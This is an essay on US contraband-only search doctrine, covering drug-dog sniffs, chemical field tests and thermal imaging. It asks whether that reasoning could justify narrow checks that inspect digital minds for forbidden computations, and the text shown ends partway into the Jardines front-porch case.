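# Contraband-only searches, from dog sniffs to thermal imaging, as a model for narrow checks on digital minds

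## The question and the terms it uses

In the United States, police may lead a trained drug dog around a lawfully stopped car without a warrant or any reason to suspect the driver of carrying drugs. Courts reason that the dog reacts only to illegal drugs, so the sniff reveals nothing about the lawful things in the car. Since nobody has a right to keep illegal drugs secret, the driver loses no privacy that the law protects. By the same reasoning, a test that can reveal only contraband, meaning something the law forbids a person to possess at all, is not a "search" under the US Constitution. This is the contraband-only rule, and scholars call the tests it covers binary searches.

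A second, hypothetical case is similar. A mind runs as software on a computer. A program inspects the whole computation and returns either "forbidden item present" or "forbidden item absent", and the people who ordered the inspection learn nothing else. If US courts are right that the dog leaves the driver's privacy intact, does the program leave the mind's privacy intact too? A mind is not much like the trunk of a car, and the answer depends on exactly why the courts reached that conclusion about the dog.

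### What the Fourth Amendment forbids

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It binds the government and private parties who act as its agents. Courts first ask whether officials carried out a search or seizure and, if so, whether it was unreasonable. Disputes over dog sniffs are usually about the first question, because "search" has a technical meaning in Fourth Amendment law, and the Supreme Court has two tests for it.

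The older test asks whether officials physically intruded on a protected person, place or thing to get information. In *The Two Tests of Search Law*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2025) traces it to *Silverman v. United States* (1961). In Kerr's account, police in Washington wanted to overhear a gambling ring in a row house. They entered the vacant house next door with its owner's permission and pushed a "spike mike", a microphone with a long metal rod on the end, into a crack in the shared wall. The rod went about 7⅛ inches into a wall 13 or 14 inches thick, so its tip crossed the midpoint by a fraction of an inch, where it touched a heating duct that carried the voices inside. The lower courts thought the crossing too small to matter, but the Supreme Court held that it made the listening a search.

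A test of that kind does not cover devices that can listen without touching anything. In 1928 the Court held that tapping telephone lines outside a suspect's home and office was not a search. It changed course in *Katz v. United States* (1967), another wiretap case, writing that the Amendment "protects people, not places". Under the test that grew out of Justice Harlan's concurrence, officials also conduct a search when they infringe an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. That test is still the law. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court applied it to police who had obtained location records from Google for phones near a robbed credit union, and held that collecting even two hours of a person's movements was a search.

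For about four decades, *Katz* was the only test in use. Then, in *United States v. Jones* (2012), which involved a GPS tracker left on a suspect's car for four weeks, the Court revived the intrusion test without giving up *Katz*. A driver can now challenge a dog sniff under either test. In *United States v. Fellmy* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered both challenges. A Kentucky officer had tapped the windowsill of a stopped Mustang, and his dog, Tyra, put her front paws on the sill and her nose partly through the open window before she alerted. The court found no search under *Katz*, because everything in the car except drugs stayed private. It also found none under *Jones*, because the paws touched the car only for a moment and the touch itself gave the officers no information.

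For an inspection of software, *Katz* matters more than *Jones*. Lower courts disagree about whether the *Jones* test depends on physical contact or on trespass law, and Kerr shows that the difference can decide a digital case. If police collect a suspect's email electronically from an internet provider, they make no physical contact, so there is no *Jones* search on the contact reading. On the trespass reading there might be one, because some judges accept a "virtual" trespass to data. Kerr defends the contact reading and would leave purely digital searches to *Katz*. Whether a program that inspects a running computation conducts a search would then depend on reasonable expectations of privacy.

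Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not with its reasoning, objected that nobody knows whether the *Katz* standard depends on the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to have. The public has no settled expectation about the privacy of software minds, so only the question of what ought to be private applies to them.

### What follows when an act is not a search

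Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A neutral magistrate issues one only on probable cause, which means a fair probability that contraband or evidence is in the place they want to search. The warrant must set out the scope of the search. There are exceptions, most importantly for emergencies, but a court can still review afterwards whether the search was reasonable.

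If an act is not a search, officers need no warrant or suspicion to do it, and no judge reviews whether it was reasonable. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court approved a dog sniff on the assumption that the officer with the dog knew nothing about the driver except that he had been speeding. Justice David Souter dissented, partly because if a sniff is not a search, the Fourth Amendment would not restrict police from taking dogs through parking garages or along a crowded sidewalk without suspecting anybody. Police still may not prolong a traffic stop to give the dog time to arrive, because the stop is itself a seizure. But a program can inspect a computation without stopping anything, so even that limit might not protect a digital mind, and the check could run on every such mind, all the time, for no particular reason.

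It therefore matters what counts as a search. Judge Amul Thapar, concurring in *Fellmy*, took the view that an officer who directs a dog to sniff a car is searching it, in the ordinary sense of a purposeful, investigative act, but that the search is reasonable. The outcome for the driver is the same, but the reasoning differs because a reasonable search still needs a justification, which a court can find inadequate. Someone could likewise argue that inspecting software minds intrudes on them but that the danger warrants it. The contraband-only rule supports the stronger claim that there is no intrusion on privacy to justify.

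A dog sniff for drugs is not a search because of the limited range of things it can reveal. In *Caballes*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the dog from a thermal imager aimed at a house, which it had earlier held to be a search, on the ground that the imager could detect lawful activity. The small amount of information the dog provides is not the reason, since the Court repeated in *Chatrie* that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies whatever "the quality or quantity of information" the government obtains. Nor is the reason that the dog turned out to be right about the drugs. The Court also repeated that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds, because an officer cannot know the result in advance and the act has to be a search or not when it begins. By the same standard, a program would qualify only if its report could never convey anything except the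 presence or absence of a forbidden item, and limiting the report to one word would not guarantee that.

### Digital minds and narrow checks

A digital mind is a mind that runs as computation on hardware and has, or may have, thoughts and interests of its own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes machine minds with conscious experiences, desires and a capacity for reasoning and autonomous decisions. Such minds could have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake and not only for the sake of their owners. An emulation of a particular human brain would be one example, and an AI with a very different design could be another. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies and about the criteria for deciding. This dispute does not have to be settled first, because the question about privacy is conditional: if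 such minds exist, what would they lose in a contraband-only inspection?

If a check on a digital mind does harm, part of that harm would be to mental privacy, a mind's interest in controlling who learns what it thinks, feels, remembers or intends. In *Mental Privacy*, a philosophy dissertation, Wallace-Wolf (2020) argues that people have this interest apart from any fear that someone who reads their thoughts might shame or exploit them. Reading someone's diary without permission seems wrong even if the entries record only what the writer ate that day, the reader never uses them and the writer never finds out. Wallace-Wolf's explanation is that people need to think by themselves before they think with others. Finding out what someone thinks is already a way of starting to think with them, and doing it before they are ready disrupts their thinking, much as a guest who arrives early disrupts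 the host. If that is right, a check that leaked even a digital mind's dull and harmless thoughts would do some wrong, even if nobody used them.

One reason to look inside a digital mind is that it might contain victims. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that an AI might be able to create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them. They call this "mind crime" and conclude that protective rules may need to cover harms that take place entirely in an AI's private thought. A person who imagines cruelty, by contrast, does not create anyone who suffers it.

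A rule against running such a process would make it a forbidden computation, meaning one that a digital mind may not run, just as a person may not possess contraband. A narrow check inspects a computation and reports only whether anything on a fixed list of forbidden computations is present. Bostrom and Shulman sketch something close to this, in which a digital mind with full access to somebody's private hardware reports whether criminal activity is taking place and then discards its memories of the inspection. They suggest that nothing "legitimately private" need leak. The word "legitimately" leaves room for the inspector to reveal a crime while still claiming to respect privacy, and US courts rely on the same qualification to justify dog sniffs.

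### The argument in three premises

The courts' reasoning about the car comes apart into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Disclosure: a dog sniff harms the driver's privacy only through what it tells somebody.
2. Exclusivity: the sniff tells nobody anything except whether illegal drugs are present.
3. Legitimacy: nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping illegal drugs hidden.
4. Therefore the sniff harms no legitimate interest in privacy, and it is not a search.

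Two of the premises closely follow the U.S. Supreme Court's wording in *Caballes*. Quoting its own earlier decisions, the Court held that a sniff by a well-trained dog "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics", and that no interest in possessing contraband is legitimate. The disclosure premise is less explicit, but the Court in effect relies on it whenever it measures the intrusion by what the sniff reveals and leaves out what else the sniff might do to the driver.

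The argument has a small gap. Its legitimacy premise covers only people with something forbidden to hide, but most cars contain no drugs, and sniffing one of those cars still reveals a fact about an innocent person. The argument therefore also needs the premise that innocent people have no legitimate interest in concealing their innocence. Most people will readily accept this for a car, but they may be slower to accept it for a mind, because a result of "absent" still reveals something about what somebody is thinking.

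With that addition understood, the argument for the mind runs in parallel.

1. Disclosure: a narrow check harms a digital mind's privacy only through what it tells somebody.
2. Exclusivity: the check tells nobody anything except whether a forbidden computation is present.
3. Legitimacy: nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping a forbidden computation hidden.
4. Therefore the check harms no legitimate interest in mental privacy.

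The conclusion is moral and does not extend to the legal claim about searches. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", and digital minds have no settled legal standing, so the dog cases do not govern them. The cases do offer a model of reasoning, which courts developed over decades against determined opposition. If all three premises are true of a digital mind, the conclusion follows whatever a court might one day hold, but the precedents cannot support it if any premise is false.

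The dog-sniff model also leaves out the program's access to the whole mind. Judge Whitney Hermandorfer, who wrote separately in *Fellmy*, counted three reasons behind the Supreme Court's rule. Two concern information: the sniff exposes no lawful items, and it reveals only the location of something no one may possess. The third is that officers do not have to open anything. The dog stays outside the car and smells the air, so the premise that a search invades privacy only through what it discloses hardly needed defending. The program in the hypothetical case reads the entire mind to report one fact about it. Anyone who excuses it on the courts' grounds has to maintain that this reading takes no privacy from the mind as long as nobody learns the rest.

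## How US courts came to hold that a drug-dog sniff is not a search

The Supreme Court built the contraband-only rule in three decisions between 1983 and 2005. The first gave two reasons why a dog sniff is not a search: officers do not have to open anything, and the dog's reaction reveals only whether drugs are present. A year later the Court stopped relying on the first reason, and by 2005 the rule depended almost entirely on what a test can reveal. Only this later version could cover a program that reads a whole mind.

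### *Place* and the suitcase

Raymond Place was waiting in line at Miami International Airport for a flight to New York when officers became suspicious of him. He agreed to let them search his two checked suitcases, but the flight was about to leave, so they let him go. They then noticed that the address tags on the bags did not match, found that neither address existed, and alerted the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in New York. Two DEA agents approached Place at LaGuardia Airport. When he refused to let them search the suitcases, the agents took the bags and said they would ask a federal judge for a warrant. They drove to Kennedy Airport. About 90 minutes after the agents took the bags, a trained dog there reacted positively to the smaller suitcase and ambiguously to the larger one. It was late on a Friday, so the agents kept the luggage until Monday, when they got a warrant for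 the smaller suitcase and found 1,125 grams of cocaine in it.

The main question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Place* (1983) was whether the agents could hold the suitcases. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police have been able to detain a person briefly on "reasonable suspicion", which requires specific facts that suggest a crime but less evidence than probable cause. In *Place*, the Court extended this power to luggage. But the agents had taken the suitcases to expose them to a dog, and if a sniff were a search requiring probable cause, they could not have held the suitcases for that purpose on reasonable suspicion alone. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion therefore considered whether a sniff is a search, and answered the question in two paragraphs.

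O'Connor gave two reasons. First, the dog smells the outside of a closed suitcase, which is much less intrusive than an officer rummaging through it. Second, the sniff reveals only whether the suitcase contains narcotics, and nothing about the lawful things packed in it. O'Connor added that this limited disclosure spares the owner the embarrassment and inconvenience of a fuller search. She called the sniff "sui generis", or in a class of its own, because the Court knew of no other investigative procedure so limited in both how it obtains information and what it reveals.

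Either reason can apply without the other. A microphone that picks up a conversation from across the street opens nothing, but it reveals everything the speakers say. A machine that unpacked a suitcase, examined every item and then reported only whether it had found cocaine would reveal as little as the dog does, but it would be far more intrusive. Both reasons apply to a dog sniff, so the Court did not have to say whether either would have been enough alone.

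The Court did not have to discuss sniffs to decide the case. It went on to hold that 90 minutes was too long to keep a traveler's luggage on suspicion alone, which made the cocaine inadmissible and required it to reverse Place's conviction whether or not the sniff was a search. Justices William Brennan and Harry Blackmun both objected to the discussion of sniffs as unnecessary. Place had not challenged dog sniffs as such in the trial court, the appeals court had not discussed them, and neither side had briefed or argued the issue. Blackmun thought other views were plausible, such as that a sniff is a search but so minor that reasonable suspicion justifies it.

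Blackmun also pointed out that two pending cases raised the question directly. A week after *Place*, the Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling in one of them, *United States v. Beale*, and told that court to reconsider. The Ninth Circuit still sent the case back for the trial court to determine whether officers had a founded suspicion about Beale's luggage before the dog sniffed it. The two paragraphs in *Place* had evidently not persuaded every judge that police could use dogs without any suspicion.

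In *Place*, the Court stated the exclusivity premise almost word for word. It did not state the legitimacy premise, because it called narcotics "a contraband item" without explaining why that should matter to privacy. It also did not clearly accept the disclosure premise. The Court mentioned that the suitcase stayed shut, which it had no need to do if a search harms privacy only through what it reveals to someone.

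### *Jacobsen* and the white powder

Early on May 1, 1981, Federal Express employees at the Minneapolis-St. Paul airport opened a cardboard box that a forklift had damaged. They found a tube of silver duct tape, about ten inches long, under crumpled newspaper. Inside were four plastic bags, one inside another, with about six and a half ounces of white powder in the innermost. The employees called the DEA, and an agent removed a trace of the powder on a knife blade and tested it on the spot. The test used three tubes of liquid, which turn a particular sequence of colors when a substance containing cocaine is placed in one after another. There was no evidence that the test could identify any other substance.

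In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agent was free to look again at what the employees had already uncovered. The Court considered the chemical test separately because it went further than the employees had. Seven justices, including Blackmun, joined the part of Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion that held the test was not a search.

Stevens reasoned that the test would tell the agent only whether the powder was cocaine. If it was not, the agent would not know whether it was sugar or talcum powder. Stevens then distinguished a privacy interest that society is prepared to recognize from a mere expectation, however well founded, that the authorities will not find something out. A burglar in a summer cabin during the off season may be right to think that nobody will disturb him, but the law does not protect that expectation. Congress had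 decided to treat any interest in possessing cocaine privately as illegitimate, so a positive test revealed nothing the owner was entitled to hide, and a negative test would reveal "nothing of special interest". Stevens concluded that a test that could show only whether the powder was cocaine "compromises no legitimate privacy interest".

In *Jacobsen*, Justice Stevens quoted an earlier decision under which the standard for a legitimate privacy interest must come from outside the Fourth Amendment, either from property law or from understandings that society recognizes and permits. He relied on the criminal law on drugs to conclude that people have no legitimate interest in possessing illegal drugs privately. He limited this argument to things that are illegal to possess. If the law forbids only distributing an article, people may still have a legitimate interest in keeping it in private.

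The opinion is weaker on innocent owners. Stevens thought it probably safe to assume that virtually all tests in comparable circumstances would be positive, and he judged the danger to any legitimate interest "much too remote" to make the test a search. This reasoning is persuasive for powder hidden in four bags inside a tube of tape, but less so for a test that officers could give to anyone, since most of the people tested would be innocent.

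The defendants in *Jacobsen* argued that *Place* was different because the dog had never touched Place's belongings, whereas the agent had opened their bags and taken some of the powder. Stevens replied in a footnote that the sniff in *Place* had intruded on no legitimate privacy interest because it could reveal nothing about lawful items, and that the same was true of the chemical test. Yet the passage he had just quoted from *Place* relied on both the limited information a sniff reveals and the limited intrusion involved in getting it. In *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes*, the legal scholar Ric Simmons (2005) reads the Court in *Jacobsen* as keeping the reasoning about information and ignoring the language about intrusiveness.

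By leaving out how the test was done, the Court assumed that only what a test discloses matters to privacy. It considered the agent's handling of the powder only as a possible seizure, which for property means a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. The test destroyed the powder it used, but the Court found this reasonable because the amount was a trace that the owners apparently never missed, and the agents had already lawfully detained the package. Stevens warned that an agent who arbitrarily took white powder from a neighbor's sugar bowl to test it for cocaine might well be making an unreasonable seizure, but he did not suggest that the neighbor's privacy would suffer.

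Brennan, dissenting with Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed that this test was not a search if the agent had come upon the powder lawfully, because the agents could already tell with virtual certainty that it was contraband and the test used up very little of it. He objected to the majority's much broader reasoning. In earlier cases, the Court had considered where and how a person had concealed something. In *United States v. Chadwick* (1977), for example, it had protected a double-locked footlocker because the owners had shown that they expected the contents to stay private, even though it contained contraband. The *Jacobsen* majority considered only what the test could identify. Brennan foresaw dogs roaming the streets and devices scanning homes from outside, none of which would count as a search under that reasoning.

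### *Caballes* and the speeding driver

Lower courts adopted the reasoning based on what a sniff reveals. In 1989 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC described the information from a sniff as "binary", and Simmons traces the term "binary search" to that description. The authorities had good grounds for suspicion before they tested anything in *Place* and *Jacobsen*, but not in *Caballes*.

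An Illinois state trooper, Daniel Gillette, stopped Roy Caballes on an interstate highway for driving 71 miles an hour in a 65 zone. A second trooper, Craig Graham, heard the stop reported over the radio and drove to the scene with his drug dog, although Gillette had not asked for help. Graham walked the dog around the car while Gillette was writing a warning ticket. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the troopers found marijuana. The encounter took less than ten minutes. The trial court sentenced Caballes to 12 years in prison and fined him $256,136.

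The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It noted that Caballes had seemed nervous, that his car smelled of air freshener, that he was dressed for business though unemployed, and that he had only two sport coats with him though he claimed to be moving to Chicago. The court considered these observations a vague hunch, which did not justify turning a traffic stop into a drug investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court left them out of its analysis and held, by six votes to two, that police do not need any suspicion to use a dog during a lawful stop.

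Stevens wrote the majority opinion, as he had in *Jacobsen*. Quoting that case, the Court based its decision on the content of the information the sniff reveals. According to Simmons, it could have chosen at least two other justifications. It could have treated the dog as an aid to an officer's own nose, much as a flashlight helps an officer see things already in plain view, or relied on how little the sniff intrudes, since the dog does not enter the car.

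Stevens also used his earlier distinction between privacy and secrecy to distinguish Caballes from a homeowner whose house is scanned with a thermal imager. The homeowner had lawful activity to keep private, whereas Caballes only hoped that nobody would detect the drugs in his trunk. The distinction does not depend on how strong that hope was or how well he had hidden the drugs. Society accepts a careless diarist's interest in privacy but not a careful smuggler's interest in secrecy, even though the smuggler may have much better reason to expect that nobody will find out.

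*Caballes* took the legitimacy premise from *Jacobsen* and the exclusivity premise from *Place*, helped by the defendant's concession that properly conducted drug sniffs are generally likely to reveal only contraband. Souter's dissent challenged the exclusivity premise because dogs make mistakes. Stevens answered that the record contained no evidence on error rates and that Caballes had not claimed that a false alert, by itself, reveals anything legitimately private. Stevens considered only what an alert reveals, in keeping with the disclosure premise.

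Stevens still gave some weight to how the sniff was conducted. He mentioned that the dog had stayed outside the car and that the driver was already lawfully detained, and he concluded that a sniff in these conditions "generally" does not implicate legitimate privacy interests. Souter took this wording to mean that the majority had reserved judgment on more intrusive sniffs, though he found nothing in its stated reasoning that would keep the rule from covering them. Lower courts are still working out how far the rule extends. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that a sniff at an apartment's front door is not a search, according to *Fourth Amendment* (2026), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*.

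### Access, intrusiveness and exposure

The Court has never set out a general test for deciding which techniques qualify. In a student note for the *Stanford Law Review*, Adams, in *What is Fourth Amendment contraband?*, reconstructs one from the decisions. It has three requirements:

- Access: police must have lawful access to the place or thing they analyze.
- Intrusiveness: the technique must not intrude too far on Fourth Amendment interests other than privacy.
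- Exposure: the technique must not be capable of exposing any fact that a person has a legitimate right to keep private.

The three cases fit this scheme well. Place's luggage was in a public area when the dog sniffed it, Federal Express had invited the agent to examine the package, and Caballes's car was on the shoulder of a highway after a lawful stop. The chemical test used up only a trace of powder, and the dog sniffs took a few minutes. The government lost *Place* because the agents held the luggage too long. None of the tests was supposed to reveal anything lawful.

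The exclusivity and legitimacy premises both fall under exposure. The disclosure premise lets exposure settle the question of privacy, and the intrusiveness requirement then covers possession and freedom of movement. Access is a further condition that the three-premise argument leaves out. Anyone applying the model to a digital mind would have to explain what entitles the inspecting program to enter the hardware, and the limited content of its report would not justify that entry. Intrusiveness would cover other effects on the mind, such as pausing it during the inspection.

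The list does not include accuracy, which Adams argues plays no part in the doctrine. The scheme also requires a prior answer to what counts as contraband, which Adams considers the neglected question. By the time Adams wrote, the Supreme Court had applied the doctrine to only two methods, trained drug dogs and the chemical test for narcotics. The doctrine therefore has a short record of use but a very broad rationale, and a defender of narrow checks would need to borrow that rationale.

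### Limits from the law of seizure

A technique that is not a search can still accompany an unlawful seizure, as the U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *Place* itself. Taking a traveler's luggage interferes with possession, but it can also restrain the traveler, who must wait for the bags or arrange to get them back. The New York agents knew when Place's flight would land and had time to bring a dog to LaGuardia. They also failed to tell him accurately where they were taking the suitcases, how long they would keep them or how he would get them back. The Court declined to set a fixed time limit, but it had never approved detaining a person for as long as 90 minutes on reasonable suspicion, and it applied the same standard to the luggage.

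The purpose of a vehicle stop can matter as well as its length. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) concerned roadblocks the city set up to find illegal drugs. Police ran six roadblocks between August and November 1998, stopping 1,161 vehicles and arresting 104 motorists. Officers led a drug dog around each car. A police sergeant put the average stop at two to three minutes or less for vehicles that needed no further processing, according to the opinion as published by FindLaw.

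The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the dog did not turn these stops into searches. But stopping a car at a roadblock is a seizure, and the police had no suspicion about the drivers they stopped. The Court had previously allowed such roadblocks for immigration control near the border and for catching drunk drivers, but never for a program whose primary purpose was to detect ordinary crime, and it found the Indianapolis program unconstitutional. Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought the majority gave the dog too much weight. He argued that brief roadblock stops to catch drunk drivers and check licenses were plainly constitutional, and that nothing showed the sniff made them any longer (Rehnquist 2000, in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond*). His objection is strong if all that matters is how long the stop lasts and what the sniff reveals. The majority would have to reply that a seizure needs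 its own justification, and that a search for drugs is not a traffic measure just because it happens on a road.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in *Caballes* that a similar principle should apply to a single stopped car. Under *Terry*, officers' conduct during a stop must be reasonably related in scope to whatever justified the stop. Ginsburg took "scope" to include how police treat the person as well as how long they take. She called a drug dog "an intimidating animal" and said that bringing one in makes a traffic stop broader and more adversarial. As far as the two troopers knew, Caballes had only driven six miles an hour over the limit, yet they exposed him to the embarrassment of a drug investigation on a public highway. If that was permissible, she warned, police could walk dogs around cars waiting at a red light. They could also have a dog sniff a bus passenger's bag instead of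 asking permission to search it, which would leave the passenger no chance to refuse. She made an exception for bomb dogs, because explosives are an immediate danger that would probably justify the sniff even if it were a search.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority answered that a sniff does not change the character of a lawful stop unless it infringes a protected privacy interest, and that earlier cases had established that it does not. This does not really answer Ginsburg's point. She was prepared to assume that the sniff was not a search, and she objected to the intimidation and embarrassment that an innocent driver suffers even if the dog never alerts. In *Place*, the Court had counted the avoidance of embarrassment in the sniff's favor, so it could hardly treat embarrassment as irrelevant. One could accept Ginsburg's argument and still hold that a sniff does not invade privacy, if intimidation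 is a different kind of harm. But then the contraband-only rule shows only that a sniff does not harm privacy, and officers might still need a justification for using the dog.

Ten years later, Ginsburg wrote for a six-justice majority in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015). Her opinion, which the Indiana Office of Court Services excerpted at length, describes how a Nebraska police officer named Struble stopped Dennys Rodriguez shortly after midnight. The car had veered off the highway for one or two seconds, according to Saltzburg's account of the case. By 12:27 or 12:28, Struble had returned everyone's documents and given Rodriguez a written warning. He then asked to walk his dog around the car. Rodriguez refused, and Struble made him get out and wait for a second officer, who arrived at 12:33. The dog alerted on its second trip around the car, seven or eight minutes after the warning,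 and police found a large bag of methamphetamine.

The Supreme Court disagreed with the Eighth Circuit, which had considered the delay too short to matter. A traffic stop may last as long as its "mission" reasonably requires. That mission includes checking the driver's license, registration and insurance and looking for outstanding warrants. These checks help keep the roads safe, but police use a dog sniff to look for evidence of ordinary crime. The government conceded that a sniff is not a normal part of a traffic stop, but argued that police could prolong a stop a little if they were diligent and the total time was reasonable. Ginsburg rejected this because it would give an officer who finished the traffic business quickly "bonus time" for an unrelated investigation. Without reasonable suspicion of another crime, a sniff may not add any time to the stop, whether it comes before or after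 the ticket.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the ruling could not be reconciled with *Caballes* because the whole stop had lasted a reasonable 29 minutes. Justice Samuel Alito called the ruling arbitrary and believed that Struble had reasonable suspicion anyway. Saltzburg, a law professor, thought the decision established nothing new, though it rejected reasoning that could have permitted various practices then forbidden to police. The decision adopted the part of Ginsburg's earlier dissent that treated a sniff as foreign to the purpose of a traffic stop, but not her view that bringing in a dog can make a stop unreasonable without making it longer. If one officer walks a dog around the car while another is still writing the ticket, as in *Caballes*, the sniff adds no time and the police need no suspicion of drugs.

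## Thermal imaging, front doors and the special protection of the home

In the three cases behind the contraband-only rule, police tested a suitcase, a damaged package and a car, and the tests revealed nothing about the inside of anyone's home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents used a thermal imager from across the street to learn something about the inside of a home, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search. Judges and scholars still disagree about why. Some think the imager could reveal the wrong kinds of fact, and others think the agents needed a warrant to learn any fact from inside a home. A narrow check on a digital mind might pass on the first view and fail on the second.

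### *Kyllo* and the warm wall

The agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home, one unit of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers usually use high-intensity lamps, which give off a lot of heat. Early one morning in 1992, an agent in a parked car scanned the building with a thermal imager, which detects infrared radiation and displays warmer surfaces in lighter shades. The imager measured only the heat of outside surfaces. The roof over Kyllo's garage and one side wall were warmer than the rest of his home, and much warmer than the neighboring units. The agents inferred that he was using grow lamps. They used the scan, tips from informants and his utility bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 marijuana plants.

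The Court ruled for Kyllo by five votes to four. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion, officers conduct a search when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could previously have learned only by going in. The government argued that the imager had picked up only heat leaving the house. Scalia replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound leaving a house, and that accepting the argument would leave homeowners unprotected against any sufficiently advanced device.

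The government also argued that the scan had revealed nothing intimate, and the trial court had found the same. Scalia refused to separate a home's intimate details from its other details. "In the home, our cases show, all details are intimate details," he wrote. An imager might show when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly sauna, which most people would consider intimate, or only that somebody had left a closet light on. He added that officers cannot know before a scan whether it will pick up something intimate, so under the government's approach they could not know whether the scan was legal until they had done it.

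Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the agents had only drawn inferences from what anybody could observe outside. A neighbor might notice the same warmth if snow melted faster on one roof than on the others. Stevens also pointed out that this imager could not have detected anyone in a sauna. He considered the majority's rule too narrow, because homeowners would lose protection as intrusive devices came into general use. He also considered it too broad, because police would need a warrant to aim even a mechanical substitute for a drug dog at a house. Stevens argued from *Place* that using equipment that identifies only illegal activity is not a search. A narrow check on a digital mind is this kind of equipment, so it matters whether Stevens was right about the equipment, the majority's rule, or both.

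### Two readings of the case

Four years later Stevens wrote the majority opinion in *Caballes*, and Scalia joined it. Stevens distinguished the imager from a drug dog by calling the imager's ability to detect lawful activity "critical" to *Kyllo*. On this fact-based reading of *Kyllo*, privacy protects particular facts, so a court judges a test by which facts it can reveal.

Laurent Sacharoff, a law professor at the University of Denver, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Laurent Sacharoff Supporting Petitioner* that Stevens misread *Kyllo*. He filed the brief in February 2026 to support a man whose apartment door police had checked with a drug dog. Sacharoff defends a place-based reading, on which privacy protects a place as a whole and learning any fact from inside it is an intrusion. He points out that the *Kyllo* majority never used the word "lawful" about activities in the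 home, and that Scalia invented the sauna example. On his reading, the closet light and the sauna counted equally because both were in the house. He compares surveillance of a home to trespass on land, where the trespasser is liable even if he does no damage. He also cites the English judge Edward Coke, who called a man's house his castle and fortress and valued it for his "repose" as well as his defense. Sacharoff argues that people have little repose if they must worry about exposing any fact from inside their homes.

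Sacharoff's reading of the *Kyllo* majority opinion is the stronger one. The holding covers "details of the home" and makes no exception for illegal ones, as Stevens complained in his dissent. But the majority was rejecting a distinction between intimate and trivial details, and Sacharoff acknowledges that it did not consider one between lawful and unlawful details. Scalia's practical objection also does not apply to a device that can detect only contraband, because officers using it know in advance what kind of fact they might learn. *Kyllo* therefore left some room for Stevens's opinion in *Caballes*. Scalia, who wrote *Kyllo*, voted with Stevens in *Caballes*, which suggests that he could accept the result, at least for cars.

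A court could also apply one reading to homes and the other to cars and luggage. Sacharoff believes the Supreme Court was wrong to treat even suitcases and car trunks as collections of facts to be assessed one by one, but he tells the Court that it need not overrule *Caballes* to protect homes. Cars are mobile and heavily regulated, the suitcase in *Place* was in a busy airport, and the powder in *Jacobsen* was already in the government's hands. Someone who accepts this compromise would then need to decide whether to treat a digital mind like a home or like luggage.

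### A turntable, a can of ether and an imaginary imager

Sacharoff relies on two older cases to show that the Court had treated the home as a place before *Kyllo*. One is *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), in which an officer lawfully inside an apartment suspected that the stereo equipment there was stolen. He moved a turntable to read its serial number, and it turned out to be stolen. The majority wrote that moving the turntable was a search even if it exposed "nothing but the bottom of a turntable". The dissenting justices thought such a cursory inspection too minor to count as a full search.

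*Hicks* rules out any test that depends on how important or embarrassing a fact is, but not the test in *Caballes*. An officer who turns over a turntable sees its underside and serial number whether or not it was stolen, so this method can reveal facts about lawfully owned property. A judge who follows the fact-based reading can therefore agree that the officer conducted a search.

In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents used a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to follow a can of ether, which drug producers use, into a home. They relied on the ether's presence there to get a warrant. The government called the beeper a "minuscule" intrusion, but the Court held that monitoring it inside the home was a search. The Court added that people suspected of drug crimes are no less entitled to protection than other suspects. Sacharoff reads that remark as a challenge to the later reasoning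 in *Caballes*, and it does suggest that the justices gave no weight to the connection with crime. But ether also has lawful uses, and a beeper reveals the can's location whatever the owner does with it, so *Karo* also fits either reading.

The readings give different results only when police use a contraband-only device on a home. Suppose an imager lights up only when aimed at a house where marijuana is growing under a lamp. Detecting the lamp would not be enough, because it is legal to own one and grow tomatoes under it. The imager would have to tell the two crops apart and reveal nothing else, not even which room the lamp is in if that would reveal something about how the family uses its house. On the fact-based reading, police could aim it at every house in a city without conducting a search. On the place-based reading, each scan would be a search because it would tell police something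 about the inside of a home, even if only that nobody there was growing marijuana.

This disagreement is mainly about the legitimacy premise. Someone who takes the place-based view can agree that the imager reveals only marijuana and that it harms the homeowner only through what the police learn, but they deny that a fact about contraband loses its protection when it comes from inside a home. Sacharoff's comparison with trespass gives a reason to doubt the disclosure premise too. If entering is the injury, whether or not the intruder does any damage, then an intrusion might wrong the homeowner before anyone learns anything. The place-based view does not need this stronger claim, and most of Sacharoff's brief concerns facts that police do learn.

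### *Jardines* and the front porch

Something close to the imaginary case happened in Florida, where police took a drug dog onto Joelis Jardines's front porch. The dog sniffed at the base of the front door and alerted. If a trained dog reveals only drugs, the police had used a contraband-only test on a home, and the Court faced a choice between the reasoning of *Caballes* and the language of *Kyllo*.

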